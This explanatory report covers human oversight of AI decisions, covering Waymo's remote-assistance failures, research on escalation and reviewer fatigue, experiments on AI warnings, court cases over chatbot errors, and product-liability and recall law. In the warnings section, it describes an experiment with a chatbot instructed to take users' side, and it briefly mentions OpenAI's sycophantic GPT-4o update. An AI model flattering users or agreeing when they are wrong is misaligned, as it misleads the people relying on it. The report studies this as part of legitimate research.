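Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, about a month after Waymo's school-bus software recall, a school bus was picking up children in Austin. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

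The escalation rule worked, since the car stopped and asked the assistant the right question. Automation bias is not an obvious explanation either, because the stopped car gave the assistant no reason to think it was safe to go. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which may have misled the assistant. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

A mistaken "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a mistaken "No" could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore require a second person to confirm a "No", or program the car to stay stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm. Either change would leave some cars stuck behind parked buses, and the first would need more staff.

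### The San Francisco blackout

Remote assistants can also fail because too many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

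According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Each request may have been sensible, but there were too many for the assistants to handle.

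#### Why unusual cases arrive together

Unusual cases often share a cause. A single power failure can turn off hundreds of traffic lights, and each one can cause problems for many self-driving cars. If a computer failure forced local doctors to write their referrals by hand, the hospital would get as many handwritten letters in a few days as it usually gets in a month.

Suppose a review team can handle 60 requests an hour and usually gets 40. If the requests were independent of one another, more than 60 would arrive in only about one hour in 800. But suppose a blackout causes 200 requests an hour for three hours. The team handles 180 of the 600 requests, which leaves 420 waiting. Requests then return to 40 an hour, so the team reduces the backlog by only 20 an hour and needs 21 hours to clear it.

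If the team answers requests in order, someone who joins the queue at the end of the third hour waits seven hours. Recovery time depends heavily on the team's spare capacity. If 50 requests an hour kept arriving instead of 40, clearing the backlog would take 42 hours. A stalled car can also block other cars, which then need help too.

#### Escalating less when the queue is long

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how an escalation rule should respond to a backlog. Their system escalates a case when

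*E*(1 − *a*) > *M*

where *E* is the cost of a wrong answer, *a* is the chance that the system is right, and *M* is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. As the queue grows, *M* rises, and the system keeps more cases for itself.

In the example above, adding a request when 420 are waiting makes the queue one request longer for the next 21 hours. If each hour of waiting costs $2, that adds $42 to the $25 cost of the review. With the hospital's other figures unchanged, the chance of a miss must then be at least about 1.7% to justify a review, up from 0.625%.

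The system also has to learn how often it is right, and it gets feedback only on cases that a reviewer has finished. If it became overconfident early on, it would stop escalating cases and get no feedback to correct its overconfidence. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough reviews. In their tests on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when experts could answer at once, but a large difference when they couldn't.

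Their model assumes that experts are always right, that cases arrive independently, and that the system's accuracy at a given level of confidence never changes. A blackout could break the last two assumptions, because the requests share a cause and the conditions are unfamiliar. A system that escalated less during the surge might then be making its own decisions when they were least reliable.

#### Reviewers who get tired

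Reviewers' accuracy can also change within a day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues trained systems that take account of the time and the reviewer's recent accuracy, and that escalate fewer cases when this accuracy drops.

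This version was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time, when tested with simulated reviewers modelled on three people who labelled images. Most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern. Removing the feedback on recent accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The hospital could perhaps get much of this benefit by giving clinicians the hardest letters at the hours when they do best.

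The improvement was similar with a simulated chest X-ray reviewer, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the reviewer's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They have not tested the system with working clinicians. They also acknowledge that the system reduces human oversight when it estimates that a reviewer is tired, and that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor staff.

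### Designing review so that it works

#### Test cases with known errors

The hospital can measure its catch rate by mixing letters with known errors into the ones clinicians read. If it added 100 of these letters in a year and clinicians caught 80, the 95% confidence interval would be about 71% to 87%. Review alone is better than retraining alone over five years if the catch rate is above about 68%, so this result would be enough to show that review is better. At $25 a letter, the test would cost $2,500.

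After retraining, the test letters would also raise the share of letters with an error from 1% to about 3%. This might keep clinicians more alert, though there is little evidence that it would. Easy test letters can also give false reassurance. In a set of labelled images that Mou and colleagues analysed, nine people passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. The hospital should therefore use test letters that resemble the tool's real misses, and spread them through the day.

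#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common recommendation is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot influence them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this order with 70 doctors working through written diagnostic cases. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's view, and 85% when they saw the AI's view first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

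This is evidence against a rule that people should always go first. But the AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so the trial favoured whichever order led doctors to follow it. The hospital, by contrast, sends letters to clinicians because the tool often gets those letters wrong. Everett and colleagues also found that doctors could influence the AI. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first.

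For a handwritten letter, the clinician only has to choose between urgent and routine, so hiding the tool's answer adds almost no work. The hospital could show the answer afterwards and ask the clinician to look again if it differs from their choice.

When reviewers need to see the AI's answer, a signal about each case may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also miss errors that the other models share.

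#### Staffing for a surge

If the review team in the earlier example could call in enough staff to handle 120 requests an hour, only 240 requests would be waiting after the blackout. The team would clear them in three hours instead of 21. If the extra staff took an hour to arrive, the team would still need less than four hours. The hospital could keep a list of clinicians willing to read letters at short notice, which costs much less than employing them all year.

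Reducing unnecessary requests also helps. If better information halved the requests during the blackout to 100 an hour, the backlog would fall from 420 to 120. Waymo has done this by giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars would then make more decisions without human help, so Waymo would need to check that they crossed as safely as before.

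Remote assistants may also need to free particular cars first because, as Smith points out, some stalled Waymos were blocking others. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a triage system. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase capacity, so the city cannot judge whether Waymo could cope with another blackout.

#### What happens when nobody answers

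A system that escalates a case needs a safe default for when no answer comes. In Austin, staying behind the bus was safe, but stopping in an intersection during a blackout blocked ambulances. Smith writes that a car arguably does not deserve to be classified as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not. A better default would be to keep moving safely or pull over.

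Putting unread letters in the hospital's urgent queue is a safe default when there are only a few. Several hundred at once would fill the queue and delay patients who urgently need care. Someone, perhaps a nurse, would then need to look quickly at each letter and pick out the most worrying ones.

#### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review gradually. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

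The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch. The company must follow its safety protocol and cannot change it without written approval from all parties, including the state.

An earlier Utah pilot, for renewing existing prescriptions, has a similar design. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This reduces protection, because a physician who reviews a prescription afterwards can stop the treatment but can't prevent the first dose. For an acne cream,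 the harm will usually be reversible. Under continuous review, however, a physician who approves hundreds of sound prescriptions may stop reading them closely, and carefully checking a random sample could measure the error rate better.

The first 100 or even 500 patients are too few to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians catch every error. If they caught only 22.5%, as in the lung pathology trial, the limit after 500 patients would be about 2.7%. An unusual group that made up 5% of patients would contribute only about 25 of the first 500, so errors could affect up to 11% of that group even if physicians found none. The state could ask Nolla to add test cases from such groups before moving to weekly samples, and to return to full review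 whenever it changes the model.

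## What warnings change, for users and in court

A hospital with too few clinicians to read every doubtful letter might put a warning on the referral tool's screen instead. The warning would cost almost nothing, but it would protect patients only if somebody read it and acted differently.

Organisations disclose weaknesses in several ways. A general notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears beside every answer. Documentation, such as a manual or a system card (a provider's published report on a model), describes particular weaknesses to the organisations that deploy the system. A warning at the moment of risk appears only in conditions where the system often fails. A system can also express uncertainty in the answer itself, for instance with a percentage or the words "I'm not sure".

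The EU's AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Such a label gives people no information about how the system fails.

### What a usable warning contains

Suppose the referral tool displays the notice "This tool uses AI and may make mistakes. Please check important results." A clerk can't do much with this, because the hospital bought the tool to work out which letters are important. A usable warning gives the condition, the likely error, how often it happens and what to do instead:

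*"This letter appears to be handwritten. In about 4 of every 100 handwritten letters, the tool marks an urgent case as routine. Do not file this letter. Put it in the clinician's tray."*

A doctor with an urgent patient already knows that the letter is urgent, so doctors need the miss rate among urgent handwritten letters, which is 20% if one in five handwritten letters is urgent. The hospital should therefore tell them:

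*"Our sorting tool treats about one in five urgent handwritten letters as routine. Please type urgent referrals, or phone us the same day."*

### What providers must tell deployers

The hospital can include these figures only if it or the provider has measured the failure. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply such information, from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's other high-risk requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions must state the accuracy that deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the human oversight measures and any known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people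 and what kind of input it needs.

A provider that knew about the handwriting problem could not comply with Article 13 by quoting only the overall miss rate of 0.39%, because handwriting is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. But the article covers only what the provider tells the hospital, and does not require anyone to pass the warning on to clerks, doctors or patients.

Documentation can easily fail to influence a product's users. For example, medical centres adopted Whisper-based tools despite the advice in Whisper's model card.

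### Telling people what they already know

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 70% said generative AI does so at least sometimes. When respondents marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices, "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 likes for every dislike, and "Verify the results" got 4, though one respondent remarked that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Some wanted to know how often AI is wrong and on which subjects, and others wanted to know how to check.

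Kelley and colleagues advise against vague, repeated warnings. But people may like a phrase that does nothing to protect them. Respondents also liked "constantly improving", which is closer to advertising than a warning. Three of the five researchers worked at Google, which sells AI products.

Experiments that measure behaviour give better evidence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A more specific banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, made them trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

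But they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A company that measured only trust would therefore have concluded that its warning worked. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, since the 95% intervals include a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

Making people acknowledge a warning doesn't necessarily help either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 writers could edit a paragraph that an AI had written to express their views. Some had to dismiss a pop-up with a message such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" before editing and again before choosing a final version. Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, and none of the pop-ups reliably changed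 that rate. Apparently most writers were willing to accept the distortion, since the warnings would have helped if they had simply been unaware of it.

Telling users directly to be careful may not work any better. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of the AI's advice. The instruction improved the results in only one.

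### When a warning does work

Some warnings change what people do. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark or, in another version of the task, light. An AI gave the students advice that was wrong for one type of sample. The researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the students told about errors followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, which can persist after people stop using the AI.

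In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. The task probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the other studies, because anyone who became suspicious could immediately see whether dark or light cells predominated. In a third experiment, however, people who had both the AI and the warning made more errors than people who worked without the AI, so withdrawing this biased AI would have prevented more errors than warning people about it.

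Warning users about a chatbot's purpose also worked. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed public policies with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, and it was less persuasive when they were told of this aim. About 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI, so labeling it as one could add little. Disclosing its aim was more useful because people who know that a source wants to persuade them can discount its argument without checking any facts.

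### Uncertainty inside the answer

A confidence figure could be more useful than a fixed notice because it can change from one answer to the next. But people may not know what the figure means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as the share that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

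The researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources. The type of indicator made little difference to people's trust, and no detectable difference once people learned whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 on average and right ones at 3.78. One wrong answer gave a maximum dose of a blood pressure drug that was about three times the correct one.

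In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether displays of uncertainty help people answer questions. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| How the AI's uncertainty appeared | Final answers that were right | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link |
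|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66% | 67% | 56% |
| One score for the whole answer | 62% | 66% | No significant change |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 65% | 67% | 32% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 65% | 73% | No significant change |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unmarked words then looked safe. People who saw a score for each step checked less themselves, apparently relying on the scores instead. The scores were also a poor guide, because models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. A system with better calibrated scores might produce better results.

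Giving people evidence or sources to check seems more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true in cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the AI was right, people who saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without its help. When the AI was wrong, the evidence didn't make them less accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

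### Why people stop noticing

People who repeatedly see a warning without consequence tend to stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. If the referral tool displayed its general notice on all 100,000 letters, an urgent case would have gone wrong in only 390 of them, or one in 256. A clerk who ignored the notice would nearly always be right. If the warning appeared only on handwritten letters, clerks would see it a twentieth as often, and it would be relevant to one in 25 of those letters, about ten times the rate for the general notice.

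There is little direct evidence of habituation to AI warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people how much the disclaimers on short passages of advice had influenced them. A banner at the top scored 3.26 out of 5 on average, but passages with no disclaimer scored 3.12, so the ratings are not a reliable measure of influence. Most of the other experiments last a single short session, so they can't show what happens after a clerk has seen the same message every day for months. These experiments probably make warnings look more effective than they would be in regular use.

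Chatbots' answers to medical questions now rarely include a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor or cannot give medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found such disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model tested and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The researchers accessed the models directly, so they would not have counted a notice that a company displays in its app.

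However, most chatbots still told people to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended professional help. A referral is more useful than a statement about what the model is, because it tells the patient what to do. The models also used more urgent wording for more serious cases. But the researchers judged that about a third of the questions needed only online advice at first. If a chatbot recommends a doctor almost every time, patients may learn to ignore the recommendation even when it matters.

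### Users who cannot check the answer

A warning is useful only if it changes what a person can sensibly do. Suppose a clerk learns that the tool misses urgent cases in 4% of handwritten letters, but has no medical training and can't tell which ones. If the clerk can only file each letter as the tool suggests, the expected harm is the same with or without the warning. If the hospital pays $25 for a clinician to review each handwritten letter the clerk passes on, each review prevents an average of $160 of harm, so the warning is worth $135 a letter.

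*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) follows up an earlier study in which people were taught where a language model was weak, but their answers did not become more accurate when they used it. The researchers gave similar lessons to 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, and asked when they would use the model. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures. Someone who knows that the model is bad at statistics may be bad at statistics too, so teaching can improve people's judgement of the model without improving their answers.

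The lessons raised the share of correct predictions on questions about general facts from 13% to 87%, but also lowered it on moral scenarios from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions of weaknesses to questions they didn't fit. A hospital could expect similar confusion if it warned staff about "unclear letters", but not if it warned them about handwritten ones, which everyone can recognise.

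### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied for a partial refund and was refused.

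In the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company carelessly gave wrong information and the customer reasonably relied on it. Air Canada pointed to the web page with the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or have to check one against the other. The ruling mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong. Such a notice might have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable, but the tribunal would probably still have asked why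 a customer should have to check the airline's statements about its own fares.

### The radio host and ChatGPT

OpenAI's warnings to users helped it win a different kind of case, a defamation suit. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge dismissed the claim on 19 May 2025.

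MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl, the user, that it could be inaccurate. Riehl also admitted he did not believe the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary. The ABA Journal reports that the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, which means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. The warnings were therefore only part of the reason OpenAI won, and the ruling doesn't establish that a warning would be enough by itself.

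Several differences explain why Air Canada lost and OpenAI won. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money as a result, while Riehl did not believe ChatGPT. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the customer reasonably relied on the information. Walters was not the user, and his defamation claim depended partly on whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. Air Canada was also the authority on its own fares, whereas ChatGPT was summarising someone else's document.

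So a notice to the user can affect the rights of someone who never saw it. If Riehl had believed the accusation despite the notices, it could have damaged Walters's reputation as much as if there had been no notices. The judge's reasoning would be harder to apply to the hospital's patients, because a patient whose urgent letter goes to the wrong queue is harmed whatever the clerk believed about the tool.

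Neither decision binds other courts. Business Law Today notes that the Canadian ruling did not come from a court, and the Georgia ruling came from a trial court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the Walters case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot content.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

When lawyers cite court decisions that an AI invented, courts hold the lawyers responsible. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT's website already carried a notice that it might produce incorrect information, but one of the lawyers told the court he had not realised it could invent cases. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Lawyers have to check what they file, and these two had stood by the decisions even after the court questioned whether they existed.

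Some later courts went further. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines were not deterring others. In Ayinde v. Haringey (2025), the High Court in London concluded that guidance alone was not enough to prevent lawyers from misusing AI.

Unlike an airline customer, a lawyer has both a professional duty to check and an easy way to do it. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and if it isn't in any legal database, the lawyer has found the error. The notice hardly affects the outcome, because the lawyer had to check the citations anyway. Warnings also have limits for people who can check, since lawyers kept filing invented citations after notices, official guidance and widely reported fines.

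### Contract terms

Providers also use contracts to pass risk to business customers. A contract for the referral tool might offer no guarantee of accuracy, make the hospital responsible for checking the results and limit the provider's liability to one year's fees. If the annual fees were $200,000 and the hospital had to pay patients $1.5 million, it could recover at most $200,000 from the provider. It might recover nothing if the contract required a clinician to read every handwritten letter and the hospital had not arranged this.

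Such terms generally bind only the provider and the hospital, so they don't take away a patient's right to sue either of them. In England and Wales, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and makes many of its other exclusions valid only if they are reasonable. Courts also generally don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. A liability cap therefore might not protect a provider that knew about the 4% miss rate but told the hospital that the tool handled all letters equally well.

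A company that relies on a contract also has to prove what the contract says. Air Canada argued that its terms protected it from Moffatt's claim, but the defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

The hospital can negotiate its own terms. It could require the provider to report any newly discovered weakness within, say, five working days, giving the condition, the likely error and its measured rate. It could also ask for the right to suspend the tool for the affected letters without paying for them. The provider may resist putting its failures in writing, because the record could later show what the provider knew and when.

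## The provider's legal duties once it knows of a failure

A provider's records of its own failures can become evidence against it. Suppose the referral tool marks a handwritten letter as routine, and the patient's cancer spreads during a three-month wait. The patient sues, and the provider has to hand over an email its engineers sent a year earlier reporting the 4% miss rate. The email shows that the provider could foresee the harm and had time to prevent it.

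### Why knowledge matters

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the provider failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution when

*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, *B* is weighed against that part. For a hospital with no reviewers, retraining costs $300,000 once and prevents $560,000 of harm a year. A provider that has measured the failure can make this comparison, so it would struggle to argue that doing nothing was reasonable.

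A provider can be liable for a failure it didn't know about but should have. US courts generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, including what reasonable testing would have revealed. A provider that refused to test its tool on handwriting could still be liable for what the tool misses in handwritten text.

Actual knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which a company pays on top of the victim's compensation as punishment. In California, the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness in the fuel system, and the jury heard evidence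 that the company had passed over cheap fixes to save money. The US Supreme Court has since indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but at nine times, compensation of $1.5 million could still bring punitive damages of $13.5 million.

A provider needs a cost-benefit analysis to choose a sensible response to a known failure and to defend that choice, but a jury may dislike seeing a price put on a missed cancer. The analysis is most damaging when it shows that a fix was worthwhile and the provider still didn't make it. But a provider that avoided the analysis would lose its best evidence that it acted reasonably.

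A claim can be hard to win even when the provider knew about the fault. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people injured by AI products have very few legal options in the United States. Contracts often limit developers' liability, and even a system's designers may be unable to explain its decisions. The engineers' email would help the patient prove that the provider knew about the fault, but the patient would also have to prove that the delay made the cancer worse.

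### When a safer design was available

Besides claiming negligence, the patient could claim that the product was defective. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law in works called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under its 1998 Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

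The alternative design has to be safer overall, so one that would have prevented this patient's injury doesn't qualify if it would have created equal or greater dangers for other people. The retrained referral tool prevents 150 misses a year in handwritten letters and causes 38 in typed ones, so it passes this test when nobody reviews the letters. If the hospital already has good reviewers, retraining prevents a net of only four misses, and the provider could reasonably argue that the old design was just as safe in use. The patient's lawyers might then propose keeping the old model for typed letters and using the new one for handwriting. A patient harmed by the regression in typed letters could propose the same.

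States apply different tests for design defects. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This favours victims who can't inspect how the product works.

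### Warnings before and after the sale

A product can also be defective because the provider failed to give a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. The referral tool's provider would mainly need to warn the hospital, because patients don't know which software sorts their letters. But a manufacturer can't always rely on a customer to pass on a warning or act on it, especially when the danger is serious.

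A good warning is a defense to a claim of failure to warn, but it doesn't excuse a bad design. Under the 1998 Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place. The previous Restatement, from 1965, allowed sellers to assume that people would read and follow warnings.

The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez (1998). A tyre exploded and injured a mechanic who was mounting it on a rim of the wrong size, although its label warned against this. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available and competitors were already using it. The hospital's provider would have a similar problem if it relied on a notice about handwriting when it could have retrained the tool.

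Sometimes a manufacturer learns of a danger only after it has sold the product. Under the Restatement, it then has to warn customers if a reasonable seller would. This depends on four things:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- whether it can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume they don't already know;
- whether it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
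- whether the risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A provider that runs the referral tool on its own servers has a list of every hospital using it and could warn them the same day, so it would have little excuse for staying silent. A company that sold toasters through shops would struggle to find its customers.

The Restatement imposes a much narrower duty to repair a product after a sale. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. An American provider could therefore have a duty to warn the hospital about handwriting but no duty to retrain the copy it had already sold. This rule makes most sense for a product the seller has handed over. If a provider keeps supplying the same tool, the patient could argue that each new version or contract renewal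 is a new supply of a design the provider knows is defective.

### Whether a repair admits the fault

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence largely keeps retraining from being treated as an admission that the old version of the tool was defective. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the victim can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

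The protection covers only repairs made after the injury. Suppose the tool misses patient A's letter in March, the provider releases a retrained version in June, and a hospital still using the old version misses patient B's letter in September. Patient B can use the June release to prove a defect because it came before B's injury, but patient A can't. Patient A could still use it for another purpose, such as showing that a repair was possible if the provider denied it. Many federal courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident even when they exclude the repair that followed, so a published account like OpenAI's on its sycophantic GPT-4o update might be admissible.

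State rules differ too. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the California Supreme Court decided that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, in which the victim need not prove carelessness. The court reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a product dangerous just to keep a repair out of evidence, because leaving it dangerous would bring many more lawsuits. A company sued in California over an AI product therefore has some reason to worry that a fix could be used as evidence against it.

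It is still a poor reason to delay. If the provider postponed retraining by six months, the tool would miss about 56 more urgent cases at a hospital without reviewers. Each of those patients could use the engineers' email to show that the provider knew of the failure. Delay would keep one piece of evidence out of the first patient's lawsuit but create many new claims that would be harder for the provider to defend.

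### Recalls of vehicles and medical devices

Carmakers have a stricter duty than most companies. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and fix the defect, generally free of charge. It must report to NHTSA within five working days of that decision. NHTSA can also order a recall.

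Fixing a fault doesn't remove the provider's duty to report it. Waymo filed its school-bus recall even though every affected car already had the hotfix. The filing gave the regulator and the public a description of the fault. Because it recorded both the defect and the remedy, NHTSA could later open a query into whether the remedy worked.

General Motors showed what can happen when a company repairs a defect quietly. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch but kept the old part number, which made it harder for investigators to find out why older cars were crashing. GM did not begin its recall until 2014. It paid a $35 million civil penalty for the delay and later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. A compensation fund accepted claims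 for 124 deaths.

The five-day limit starts when the company decides that a safety defect exists, so a company could gain time by continuing to investigate. The courts have restricted this by treating a manufacturer as knowing what its own information clearly shows, but it can still be hard to say on which day scattered incidents became a known defect.

No such recall law covers most AI products. If the referral tool were a medical device under US rules, the provider would generally have to tell the FDA within ten working days of starting a correction meant to reduce a risk to health. A chatbot company that corrects a dangerous behaviour usually has no equivalent federal duty.

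### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

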